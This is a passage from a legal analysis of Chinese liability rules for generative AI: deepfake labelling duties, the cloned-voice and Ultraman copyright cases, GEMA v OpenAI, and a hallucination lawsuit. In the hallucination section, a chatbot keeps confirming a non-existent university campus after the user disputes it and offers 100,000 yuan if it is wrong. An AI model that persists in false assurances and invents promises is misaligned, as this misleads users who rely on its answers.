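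Using administrative rules this way helps claimants, because proving that a recording had no label is much easier than proving what a careful company would have done. It is also fair to companies, which know the rule in advance. But the provisions and the labelling measures are only departmental rules, so it is safer to treat a breach as evidence of fault than as fault in itself. The operator can then still show that it took an equally good precaution.

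The breach must also have contributed to the harm. The missing label supports the mother's claim, because a spoken notice might have made her suspicious. The missing filing does not, because she would have believed the recording just as readily if the operator had filed. In the Guangzhou case, the link between the missing label and the copying seems weak, because labelling a picture as AI-made does not stop the generator from copying someone's work.

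Complying with the rules is not a complete defence either. Liu and Ma argue that labelling does not excuse an infringement, using pornography as an example. Similar reasoning applies to the man whose voice the fraudster cloned, because he never agreed to its use, labelled or not.

### The division of duties between providers and users

Liu and Ma think that China's rules focus too much on providers. Checking everything a popular generator produces is difficult and expensive, and they warn that a heavy duty to do so would hold back innovation. The user decides what to ask for and what to do with the result. They also reject a proposal to treat all deepfake systems as high-risk, because stricter design rules would not stop people who deliberately misuse a lawful tool.

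This argument is strongest for general-purpose tools. But a company that sells voice cloning can often prevent misuse cheaply. For example, it could ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud before it clones the voice, which would make it harder to use a recording taken from the internet. The user's harmful choice does not excuse the company from making such a check.

Liu and Ma use German law to explain why users owe a duty of care to strangers. It requires people to take reasonable steps against dangers they create or control. One of their examples is an old case in which a vet ordered the emergency slaughter of a cow with anthrax and failed to protect a butcher who had a wound on his hand. In another, a Hamburg haulage firm sent out a wagon with only one driver, which meant thieves could take the goods whenever he left it.

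Both cases involved professionals who could foresee the danger. Liu and Ma extend the duty to ordinary users because these users cause much of the harm from deepfakes, and because Article 1019 of the Civil Code already forbids anyone to violate another person's portrait rights by forging their image. But they would ask more of professionals than of ordinary users.

Their proposed duties depend on how someone uses the system:

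- Nobody may use a deepfake to manipulate or deceive a particular person deliberately if this would seriously harm that person or someone else.
- Everyone must label deepfakes, and must label other generated content when uploading it to a platform.
- Everyone must check output for obvious illegality or falsehood, as far as a reasonable person could foresee the problem.
- Businesses must tell consumers that they use generative AI, and explain more when the effects on a person are serious.
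- Professional users in high-risk settings must also train their staff, control the quality of input data, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

The labelling duty needs a test for what counts as a deepfake. Liu and Ma would ask whether an ordinary social media user, scrolling quickly, might take the content for real. Some people can spot blurred teeth or odd outlines around the eyes, but Liu and Ma think the law should not assume such skill.

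Users' duty to check output depends partly on the provider. Liu and Ma accept that users can foresee a problem only if they know what the system does badly, so they want providers to give clear instructions and describe known risks. Their proposal would therefore relieve providers of less work than their criticism suggests.

A contract may restrict a user further. If a publisher hires an actor to record an audiobook and the actor submits a recording made entirely with a clone of their own voice, the publisher has not received the personal performance it paid for. Liu and Ma would treat this as a breach unless the publisher had agreed to it, but they would allow the actor to use AI as an aid.

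Existing law already deals with deliberate abuse. In one of the Beijing court's cases, Sun, a member of a photography chat group, used AI to turn the profile picture of another member, Cheng, into cartoons in revealing clothes. Sun posted one to the group and, after Cheng objected, privately sent Cheng more, including one with three arms. The court held that the group post violated Cheng's rights to portrait and reputation, and that the private pictures violated Cheng's dignity. Sun had to apologise and pay damages for emotional harm. Liu and Ma's scheme would make more difference when a user is careless, for example by passing on a fake without checking it.

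The Renmin report deals with longer chains of companies. Yang and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a model on a supplier's data, a platform that runs the model, another company that builds an app on it, and a user who produces something harmful with the app. Each has a different degree of control and can foresee different things.

Yang and colleagues propose assigning liability to whoever caused the harmful content. If a vague request produces infringing content because the provider trained on such material without safeguards, they treat the provider as the infringer. The user is the infringer if the system repeated infringing material that the user supplied. If both contributed, they are joint infringers under the proposal.

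They also relate a provider's duties to its control over the system. A company that trained its own model can choose the data, unlike one that rents a model. A company that deals directly with the public can watch for abuse, whereas one that sells access to app developers may never see the apps' users.

This is a sensible guide to fault, but the treatment of shared causes is too simple. Under the Civil Code, people who commit a tort together are each liable for the whole loss. If they act separately and neither act alone would have caused the harm, Article 1172 divides the loss between them, equally if a court cannot determine the shares. Article 1172 is often a better fit for a provider with poor safeguards and a user it has never met.

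The proposal also depends on evidence about how a system produced the content. Yang and colleagues would require providers to keep prompts, outputs and logs, and would presume fault if a provider refused to disclose evidence the court needed. Under Article 1165, such a general presumption needs a statute. Without one, a judge can still draw an unfavourable conclusion from a particular company's refusal.

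### The cloned voice case

On 23 April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court decided a case with almost the same chain of companies. Yin, a voice actor, found that widely shared videos used a voice like Yin's. Yin traced the voice to a text-to-speech product in an app and sued five companies.

A media company had commissioned the recordings from Yin as ordinary studio work and owned the copyright. It later gave the audio to a software company, which used a single recording to build a product that could read any text in Yin's voice. The software company sold the product on a cloud platform that another company ran. The app's operator bought it through a reseller and connected it to the app without altering it, and nobody had asked Yin for permission.

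| Company | Its part | Apology to Yin | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media company | Owned the recordings and supplied the audio | No | Jointly liable for 250,000 yuan |
| Software company | Made and sold the AI voice | Yes | Jointly liable for 250,000 yuan |
| Cloud platform | Hosted the sale | No | None |
| Reseller | Ordered the product for the app's operator | No | None |
| App's operator | Offered the voice to its users | Yes | None |

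The court first had to decide whether Yin had any rights in a voice that a machine had produced. Article 1023 of the Civil Code protects a person's voice by applying the rules on portraits. According to the court's summary, the test is whether the general public, or the public in a relevant field, can connect the synthetic voice to a particular person by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. The judges compared the two voices in court and found them highly consistent. The software company had used only Yin's recordings, which also supported the claim.

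The media company and the software company argued that the data agreement they had signed gave them permission. The court ruled that copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others make an AI version of the speaker's voice. The companies needed Yin's informed consent for that.

Yin had claimed 600,000 yuan, according to a case summary that WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, prepared for a 2025 meeting of judges. The court set the loss at 250,000 yuan after considering the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and how often people had played the product. The companies had already withdrawn the product, so the court did not need to order them to stop.

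The app's operator had to apologise because it had used Yin's voice without permission. It did not have to pay damages because those also required fault, and it had paid a reasonable price and had no reason to doubt that the seller had authorisation. The media company had to pay damages but not apologise, apparently because Yin had asked for apologies only from the software company and the operator.

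This result is fair to an honest buyer, but Yin's compensation then depends on whether the two companies at fault can pay. It also gives buyers little reason to investigate beyond the seller's assurances.

A later case shows when a business must check for consent. A company selling parenting books worked with an online promoter, whose video combined footage of a well-known education expert, Li, with an AI imitation of Li's voice. The Beijing court held the seller jointly liable with the promoter because the seller had the power to review the video and the prominent use of Li's face and voice should have prompted it to check whether Li had agreed. Someone who buys an anonymous voice from a catalogue has no such warning that consent may be missing.

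### Disagreement over recognisability

In December 2024 a court in Chengdu rejected a similar claim by an actor who objected to a voice called "Meng Shuai" in another app. *China new ruling on non infringement of personality rights by AI voice*, an analysis by the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, describes the case. The actor submitted four expert reports with similarity scores of 88% to 95%, and the app company submitted two with scores of about 63% and 65%. The judges listened to both voices and declined to rely on the actor's reports. They held that the general public would not connect the voice with the actor, and that the actor had to tolerate a reasonable degree of similarity.

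Under this test, a voice actor who is not famous would almost always lose, even though the advertisers and audiobook producers who would otherwise pay for the actor's work may recognise the actor immediately. The Beijing test also considers the public in a relevant field, so it better protects the market for the actor's work.

However, the facts of the two cases also differed. The software company in Beijing admitted that it had used Yin's recordings, whereas the company in Chengdu said that it had trained its model on open-source or authorised data. A model trained on many voices may produce one that resembles a real person's by chance, so similarity alone does not prove copying. The training records could have shown whether the company had copied the voice, but the Chengdu court did not require the company to disclose them. Yang and colleagues' proposal on withheld records would matter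 in such a case.

In May 2025, the Supreme People's Court included the Beijing decision in a collection of "typical cases", which China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) interprets as a signal to lower courts to decide similar cases the same way. The 2026 Opinions also forbid people to create or distribute recognisable digital replicas of others without consent, as Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* reports.

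A claim about a face can also fail if the person is not recognisable. Liao, who makes videos in historical costume, found that a company had turned them into face-swapping templates, replacing Liao's face but keeping the make-up, clothes, movements and lighting. The Beijing court rejected the portrait claim because viewers would see someone else. But the company had violated Liao's rights over personal information by processing the original footage of Liao's face without consent. Liao received an apology and compensation. The same reasoning might help a voice actor whose recordings went into a model that sounds like nobody in particular, although the actor would still need to prove that the company had used the recordings.

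### European and American rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides labelling duties differently. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must add machine-readable marks to the output. Deployers, meaning those who use a system in a professional capacity, must disclose deepfakes, as well as generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, the date given in Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add the marks.

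In China, a dubbing app must normally add a label that people can notice. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act instead requires the app's provider to add a machine-readable mark and leaves deployers to disclose deepfakes. China also requires platforms to check uploads, which Article 50 does not. Someone who clones a friend's voice as a private joke and posts the result online must declare it in China, but is not a deployer under the AI Act, so the duty to disclose deepfakes does not apply. Liu and Ma object to exempting all personal use, but they praise the European disclosure duty and want Chinese law to state one as clearly.

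Neither labelling regime would have compensated Yin. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is a closer American counterpart to the voice case. It lets people sue over unauthorised use of their voice, and its definition of a voice includes a simulation that people can readily identify and attribute to a particular person. This resembles the Beijing test, though the Act does not specify whether recognition within one profession is enough.

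Under the Tennessee statute, someone who makes a voice available to the public is liable only if they know that the speaker did not authorise its use. The app's operator in Yin's case would probably have avoided liability on this ground, as it avoided damages in Beijing. The statute also applies to suppliers of software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A product built from one actor's recordings might meet that description, but a general text-to-speech program probably would not, even if some users cloned voices with it.

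## The Ultraman cases: is the provider a content producer or a platform?

Ultraman is a silver giant from a Japanese television franchise. In 2024 two Chinese courts had to decide who was liable when image generators produced pictures of him without permission. Shanghai Character License Administrative (SCLA), which held an exclusive Chinese licence from Ultraman's owner, Tsuburaya Productions, brought both lawsuits and won them on different grounds. The Guangzhou Internet Court treated the provider as the infringer, while the Hangzhou Internet Court treated the provider as a platform that had helped its users to infringe.

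The difference matters because a company that produces content is responsible for it much as a publisher is, while a platform can rely on the protection of the Civil Code's notice rules. Copyright lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbour.

### Guangzhou: pictures drawn on request

The defendant in the Guangzhou case ran a website, which the judgment calls Tab, with a chatbot and an image generator. Wu Nan's Japanese-language study of the case, *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察* (2025), lists the requests SCLA tried. "Generate Ultraman" produced a picture that matched the character. Requests for Ultraman with long hair, or in the style of an illustration, produced variations on him.

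Tab argued that the 2023 Interim Measures did not apply to it because it had not trained the model, but had connected to another company's model through a programming interface. KWM's *China’s First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* explains that the court disagreed because Article 22 of the Measures counts companies that offer a generator through such an interface as providers.

To prove copying, SCLA had to show that the pictures were substantially similar to Ultraman and that the defendant had access to the original. The court presumed access because Ultraman is famous and Chinese streaming sites carry the series. Wu Nan objects that the judgment leaves unclear whose access counts, since Tab had not trained the model. The objection is sound in principle but would hardly have helped Tab, because a model that draws Ultraman when given his name has almost certainly processed pictures of him.

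On 8 February 2024 the court held that the pictures closest to Ultraman infringed the right of reproduction and the variations infringed the right of adaptation. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the court found infringement without considering Tab's knowledge, its control over the output or the user's role. Fault mattered only to damages, as in Yin's voice case.

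The court found Tab at fault for three breaches of the Interim Measures. Tab had no complaints channel, did not warn users against infringing other people's rights and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. Jiang and Wu (2024) write in *The world’s first case involving a generative artificial intelligence* that the court's focus on the duty of care shifted the burden of proving causation to the defendant, and so avoided problems of evidence that claimants face in Europe and America.

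That helps claimants, but it doesn't address a problem with causation, since none of the three omissions made the model draw Ultraman. At most, a complaints channel might have let SCLA stop the copying sooner, and a warning might have deterred a few users.

After SCLA sued, Tab blocked some keywords, but during the trial other words connected with Ultraman still produced pictures of him. The court therefore ordered Tab to ensure that normal prompts about Ultraman no longer produced substantially similar pictures, according to Beijing East IP's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable Of Copyright Infringement* (2024).

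### Hangzhou: models that users had trained

Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology ran a platform where people could generate images and train models. The platform used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large base model unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers as an add-on. One user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted the settings and published the resulting add-on. Other users could then select it, type a request and get a recognisable Ultraman nearly every time.

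Shuimu had adapted open-source base models for its service, which gave it more control over its models than Tab had. But it had not supplied any pictures of Ultraman. It argued that it offered a neutral tool and that the safe harbour should protect it.

In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court found no direct infringement, because users had chosen the training pictures and decided what to publish. It also held that Shuimu had no general duty to check uploads in advance. Shuimu would be liable only if it was at fault for the particular infringement, and China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* sets out why the court found that it was:

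- Shuimu dealt directly with the public, collected membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models.
- Ultraman was well known, and infringing pictures appeared on the platform's homepage.
- Generated pictures are normally hard to predict, but the add-on reproduced the character's features reliably, so Shuimu should have foreseen infringement.
- Shuimu told users that it would not review their content. After SCLA sued, it blocked the material and began checks, which proved to the court that it could have done so earlier.

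The court's use of Shuimu's late repairs as evidence against it is questionable. American federal courts generally exclude such evidence when a claimant offers it to prove negligence, partly so that defendants are not afraid to fix a problem. The Chinese court had enough evidence without the repairs, since the infringing models appeared under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

SCLA appealed because it also wanted a finding of unfair competition. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court dismissed the appeal on 30 December 2024. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the appeal judges counted the same late measures in Shuimu's favour, as a sign that Shuimu was not seeking an improper advantage through its business.

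Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, list the orders in both cases. The table also includes what the courts refused.

| | Tab (Guangzhou) | Shuimu (Hangzhou) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Direct infringement of reproduction and adaptation rights | Contributory infringement of the right to make works available online |
| Order | Use technical measures so that users cannot generate infringing pictures | Delete the published pictures and add-ons, stop offering the add-ons, prevent further infringement |
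| Refused | Deleting Ultraman from the training data, because Tab had not trained the model | Deleting all Ultraman material, because users might lawfully keep some for private study or enjoyment |
| Award | 10,000 yuan of 300,000 claimed | 30,000 yuan of 300,000 claimed |

Ran and colleagues show that the Hangzhou court mentioned fair use only when it refused to order the wider deletion. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* nevertheless calls the case the first Chinese judgment to treat AI training as fair use.

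### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that Tab gave its users finished pictures of Ultraman, whereas Shuimu hosted user-made add-ons. A user who types one name contributes very little to the picture, but one who collects images of a character, trains an add-on on them and publishes it has done most of what the copyright owner objects to.

The rights at issue also differed. The right of reproduction applies when a system makes the picture, and the right of making available applies when someone puts it where the public can get it. A company could therefore infringe the reproduction right itself but only help its users infringe the other.

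These points don't fully reconcile the judgments. Shuimu's service also generated pictures whenever someone used the add-on, and under the Guangzhou court's reasoning that would be copying by Shuimu. Under the Hangzhou court's reasoning, Tab could have argued that its users decided what to request and that it didn't know of any infringement until SCLA sued. Neither court had to follow the other, because Chinese judgments are not binding precedents.

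On 3 November 2025, Shanghai's Jinshan District People's Court ruled for the platform in a case with almost the same facts as the Hangzhou one. The claim was over Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user, Li, had trained and published a Medusa add-on. *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) reports that Li had to pay 50,000 yuan and the platform nothing. The platform had a complaints channel and reviewed what users published. When it received the lawsuit, it immediately removed every Medusa model and updated its list of blocked words.

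Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) adds that the Shanghai platform's user agreement included clauses on intellectual property. Shuimu said it had such clauses too, and a procedure for removing content, but the evidence did not clearly show that its site had a prominent complaints channel. Shuimu had also promoted the infringing add-ons. Prompt removal after a lawsuit seems to protect a platform mainly when it took reasonable care beforehand.

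### What Article 9 means by a producer's responsibility

The Interim Measures do not settle which court chose the better approach. Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide a service. Article 9 gives that provider the responsibility (责任) of a "producer of online information content". The phrase comes from 2020 rules on online content, which define a producer as anyone who makes, copies or publishes such content.

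Under the 2020 rules, producers may not make illegal content and must guard against vulgar or discriminatory material. Platforms have duties such as managing accounts, reviewing posts and dealing with rumours. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) considers ChatGPT both a producer and a platform, and says it should meet both sets of duties.

A claimant would have a weak argument that Article 9 makes a provider liable for every output as if its staff had drawn or written it. 责任 may mean only an administrative duty here, and providers must bear it "in accordance with law", which leaves its content to other rules. A departmental rule also could not create a new civil liability by itself.

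Xiong Qi (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the purpose of the rules in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, an article on generative platforms and copyright. The rules implement cybersecurity and data security laws, which protect national security and the public interest, so Xiong thinks they cannot decide a copyright claim between two companies and that courts should look at what a provider actually does.

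Xiong gives three reasons for treating a generator as a network service. The provider does not offer the infringing picture or store it beforehand. It cannot determine what a picture will contain, since the same request may give different results. And it delivers the picture to one user, who decides whether to publish it.

Courts could therefore borrow from the rules for storage and search services. A search engine that only answers queries does not have to know whether each result is lawful, but one that selects the links itself may have to. Similarly, Xiong would say that a generator's provider that steers users towards infringing prompts should know of the infringement. Shuimu's "IP Works" category comes close to steering users in this way.

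The comparison with search is less convincing for Tab. A search engine links to a page that someone else published, so the copyright owner can pursue that publisher. When Tab generated images of Ultraman, there was no other publisher to pursue. Tab could also block images of Ultraman for all its users, which no single user could do.

Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, treats the provider as both a content producer and a platform manager, with a duty to keep its service safe, which includes reviewing content. A provider that breaches this duty would normally bear supplementary liability. When the main wrongdoer cannot pay, the provider pays a share that reflects its own failure and may then recover the money from the wrongdoer. If the provider knew or should have known of the infringement, it would be jointly liable, possibly with punitive damages.

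The Civil Code already has a rule like this for physical places. Under Article 1198, if a stranger attacks a hotel guest and the hotel's security was inadequate, the hotel bears supplementary liability. The scheme would suit the Shanghai case if the platform had been careless, because Li was the obvious main wrongdoer. It suits the Guangzhou case badly because the requests in evidence came from SCLA itself, which was testing the site, so there was no infringing user whose liability Tab could supplement.

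Others would put the provider in a new category. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, an article in Xihua University's journal, calls the provider a "new type of network service provider" because its system is technically neutral yet takes part in making the content. Under the article's proposal, providers would still be liable only when at fault, but they would have duties to prevent infringement as well as their existing duty to respond to complaints.

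Xiong replies that a new category would need a complete set of rules on liability and exemption, which legislators could hardly write well while the technology is changing so fast. He cites American courts, which have stretched the rules on storage to cover new services. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which Xiong also cites, supports the argument less clearly. It singled out large content-sharing sites and made them directly liable unless they tried their best to obtain licences and keep infringing works from returning, so in substance it created a new category.

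Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024), in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权“双阶”避风港规则的构建*, propose a two-stage safe harbour. At the training stage, a developer could use works without asking first if it disclosed information about them, respected owners who had reserved their rights, took no direct profit from the works and paid collective compensation. It would not have to make the model "unlearn" a work later. At the output stage, it would have to handle complaints, remove duplicate works from its data, correct overfitting (learning particular examples too closely), resist attempts to extract protected works and filter content at an owner's request.

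This proposal's duty to remove duplicates could help, since a model is more likely to reproduce a picture that appears many times in its training data. But several of the output duties concern training, so a company that rents a model would need a shorter list. Tab, for example, could not have removed duplicates from data it had never held. The ban on direct profit might also exclude most commercial developers, depending on how a court read it. An exemption for training would limit copyright owners' rights, which is a matter for the legislature.

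The newest of these proposals varies the safe harbour by type of output. Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构*, divide generated content into "twin", "companion" and "native" content. Twin content barely differs from what the user put in, and they consider its risk of infringement high. An example might be an uploaded picture of Ultraman returned with a new background. For twin content, they would also require providers to warn users and promptly block infringing material.

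### Removing a picture that does not exist yet

Notice and removal works well when there is a file to remove. Shuimu could delete the published pictures and the add-ons, and without the add-ons its users lost the easiest way to draw Ultraman. Tab had nothing comparable to delete. SCLA had itself asked for the pictures it complained about, and deleting them would not have stopped the next user from getting similar ones.

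Xu Wei's *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用* (2024) argues that the notice rule can still apply to generative AI despite this change. A complainant can identify the content with screenshots and a record of the conversation. The "necessary measures" that the Code requires would then mainly mean preventing the model from producing that content again. Xu Wei would make the extent of this duty depend on the provider's business and the state of the technology, and would limit how long it lasts.

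Under this approach, a notice to Tab would concern what its generator might produce next. Tab could respond in several ways, but none would fully solve the problem.

A provider can block the word "Ultraman" with little effort, but Tab's experience shows that other words easily get round the block. A user could also describe a silver giant with a lamp on his chest. The block would stop lawful requests too, perhaps including one from a licensed toy maker.

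Checking each picture before the user sees it deals with prompts that describe a character without naming it. Xiong doubts that this can work, because video sites' filters compare an upload with a stored copy, while a generator makes a new picture each time. This is a fair objection to exact matching, but a weaker one to software that recognises a character in new pictures. Such software will also catch some parodies and harmless lookalikes.

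The developer can also change the model, but Xiong would count this as a necessary measure only when a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content. The prompt "Generate Ultraman" would probably meet this test. Xiong rejects a duty to adjust parameters in advance, arguing that nobody can yet tell why a model reproduces a particular work or which training data caused it.

Developers do not always need to know that. They can train a model further to refuse requests for a character, then compare its output on the same prompts before and after. They can also test for famous characters before release. Xiong's limit is reasonable for an obscure illustration that no tester would think of, but too generous for Ultraman. It also does not help with a company like Tab, which cannot change a rented model's parameters and must use filters, persuade the developer to act, or switch to another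 model.

Xiong would also require providers to label disputed output as possibly infringing. The label might make an honest user hesitate before publishing a picture, but the copy would still exist.

Under the Code, a user who receives a forwarded complaint can reply that there was no infringement. With a generator, the users a block will affect have often not made their requests yet, so they cannot reply. Xu Wei does not think this is reason enough to abandon the notice rule. Xiong worries more about users' freedom of expression and wants a working channel for objections. A provider could meet that concern by telling users when it has blocked a request and letting them contest the block, for example by showing a licence.

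It is also unclear how reliable a block must be. The Guangzhou order requires that normal requests not produce a recognisable Ultraman, so even one in ten thousand might breach it. Xu Wei's standard would require the provider to do only what is reasonable, which suits a system with random outputs better. The court could still expect the provider to prove it had done so, for example by repeatedly testing the prompts in the complaint and submitting the results.

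The damages in both cases were small, and the orders to stop were probably worth more to SCLA than the 40,000 yuan it won in total. In a later article, *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025), Xu Wei argues that damages against providers should generally be low, because their fault is usually negligence and an output often reaches only one person. Xu would count the possibility that a model will repeat the infringement only if it is likely enough. The argument fits Tab better than Shuimu, because Shuimu's users could share an add-on with everyone on the platform.

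### GEMA v OpenAI

A German court has since ruled more firmly on who is responsible for outputs. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. According to Conventus Law's *Germany*, GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word. OpenAI replied that users produced the outputs with their prompts and were responsible for them.

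On 11 November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It held OpenAI responsible because the company chose the training data and designed and ran the models, while the users' prompts were simple. The court granted an injunction, disclosure and damages, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. Hitz (2026) concludes in *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)* that operators are liable when a simple prompt produces complete lyrics.

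The Munich court's reasoning resembles the Guangzhou court's treatment of a user who types a character's name. But OpenAI had trained its own models, so the Munich decision does not show that a company renting a model would be equally responsible. The decision is also consistent with the Hangzhou result, since a user who trains an add-on on chosen pictures does far more than enter a simple prompt.

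The Munich court also held that the model itself contained copies of the memorised lyrics. If that is right, it weakens one of Xiong's reasons for treating generators as network services, because the provider may hold the work, in some form, before anyone asks for it. European law makes the platform defence difficult for a similar reason. The safe harbour for hosting protects companies that store information provided by users, and no user had provided OpenAI with the lyrics. Shuimu, whose users uploaded their pictures of Ultraman, would have had a better claim to the safe harbour, at least until it should have noticed the Ultraman material on its homepage.

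The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that the appeal was still open. The same day, the Munich I Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs, and that judgment was not final either. The OpenAI judgment refers to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice was due to clarify some of the same questions, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. The Court of Justice's interpretation would bind the German courts.

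## AI hallucination: the false campus case and false statements about people

A hallucination is harmful because it does not correspond to anything real, whereas the Ultraman pictures broke the law because they resembled something that already existed. A hallucination can injure a user who believes it or a person it describes, and Chinese courts have ruled on both situations. The user lost, and the person described won an apology but no money.

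### The invented campus and the promise to pay

In March 2025 a man named Liang accepted the user agreement of a general-purpose chatbot app, whose owner had also developed the underlying model. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university, and the answer described a campus that the university does not have. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an account of the case in the newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, reports that Liang told the app it was wrong, but its replies continued to confirm that the campus existed and offered the user 100,000 yuan if the content was wrong. The app acknowledged the mistake only after Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's website. It then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

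Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan. The company argued that a model's text cannot express the company's intentions, that it had taken enough care and that Liang had lost nothing. The court dismissed the claim. Neither side appealed, and CTILS cites a court notice of 29 December 2025 announcing that the judgment had taken effect.

Liang argued in part that the company owed him money because the app had promised it. Under Chinese law, a promise binds a person only if it is that person's declaration of intent (意思表示), an outward expression of a will to create legal effects. The court held that because the AI is not a person in law, it could neither make such a declaration itself nor act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model as a tool to convey its own decision. Social expectations and business practice did not yet make it reasonable to rely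 on a randomly generated promise, and there was no evidence that the company had told people it would be bound by whatever the model produced.

The point about legal personality applies to every chatbot, but the others depend on how a company uses one. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about refunds is using it to convey the shop's own terms, and customers have good reason to rely on the answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had given wrong information about claiming a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, so it did not have to find a binding promise. If the shop itself ran the chatbot, the user who lost a refund is in a position much closer to that passenger's than to Liang's.

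Some people take a chatbot's offers seriously. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* recalls a security guard to whom an AI offered a 100,000-yuan contract for his poetry, with a proposed signing date. But the court's test was whether reliance was reasonable, and relying on a chatbot's offer to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a campus is clearly unreasonable.

### Service or product

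Liang also argued that the false answer had wronged him. He would not have had to prove fault if the chatbot were a product, but the court held that it was a service and applied the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165, paragraph 1.

It started from the Interim Measures, which call generative AI a service, and added four reasons. A general chatbot has no specific use, and there is no workable standard for inspecting its quality. The information it produces is not usually highly dangerous in the sense of the Civil Code's tort rules. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control the model's output. Strict liability might also burden providers too heavily and restrict the industry.

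The reason about inspection is the best of these, because it concerns what a product is. It fits an app that people use for anything from poems to university applications, but would be much weaker for one that only calculates drug doses, which a tester can check against known answers. The reasons about control and industrial policy are arguments against strict liability and do not help decide whether something is a product. A car is a product, for example, even though its maker cannot foresee which brake will fail. The word "service" in the Interim Measures also proves little, since a departmental rule uses it to identify the companies it regulates.

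The head of the court's cross-border trade division defended the result in a comment published with the newspaper account. The judge wrote that traditional products have a fixed form, function and range of risks, while a model responds to open-ended instructions with text that nobody can fully reproduce. This is true of each answer, but a claimant could argue that the product is the app, which is the same for everyone, and that a defect in it caused the false answer. Providers can measure how often an app invents facts, even though they cannot predict when it will next do so.

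### Fault, damage and causation

Liang said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and suing. These are purely economic losses. The court explained that when someone damages another person's property or reputation, the injury to the right can itself show that the conduct was unlawful. With purely economic loss, the claimant has to show that the defendant breached a duty of care.

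The court described three duties and said their content should change with the technology and its uses. Providers must review strictly for toxic, harmful or illegal content. They must warn users prominently that answers may be inaccurate, and give an immediate warning in particular situations where major interests are at stake. They must also use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable. One such measure is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

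The court found that a false description of a campus was not illegal content and that no rule required a provider to guarantee the accuracy of every answer. The company had put notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It used retrieval-augmented generation and, according to CTILS, had completed the official filing and security assessment. The court concluded that the company was not at fault.

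The finding on warnings is open to doubt because choosing a university is a major decision and users soon stop reading a notice that appears beside every answer. However, CTILS describes the duty to give a specific warning as applying only to professional questions about personal safety or property, which may explain why general notices were enough for Liang's question.

Industry practice is also an uncertain measure of care, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An American appeals court used this reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when it held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although few of their competitors had them. Chatbot companies could be similarly slow. Liang's app repeated its claim after he disputed it. A rule requiring the app to check the university's website whenever a user disputed a fact about the university might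 have stopped the error at that point, whether or not other companies had such a rule in June 2025.

Damage and causation were easier to decide. Liang produced no evidence of a lost opportunity, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his decisions about where to apply. He had found the correct information himself and shown it to the app. The user who lost a refund would have a stronger case on both points, because the false date caused a financial loss. That user's claim would depend almost entirely on fault, and a provider with similar notices and retrieval software would have a good defence.

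According to CTILS, the court expected more of providers of specialised services in healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship, where errors can threaten life or mental health. CTILS considers it an open question what safeguards a court would require if a hallucination contributed to the death of a child or another vulnerable user.

### The dispute over strict liability

The Hangzhou court applied fault liability, the approach most prominent scholars prefer, and the 2026 Opinions have since made it the general rule nationwide. Wang Liming of Renmin University, one of China's best-known civil lawyers, supported fault liability in 2023 and returned to the subject in *再论生成式人工智能的侵权风险及其应对* (2026). Xue Jun, another legal scholar, told Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026) that holding developers responsible for the accuracy of everything their models generate was neither realistic nor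 reasonable. But Xue added that developers could not use this as an excuse to neglect their duties, and had to warn users against blind trust.

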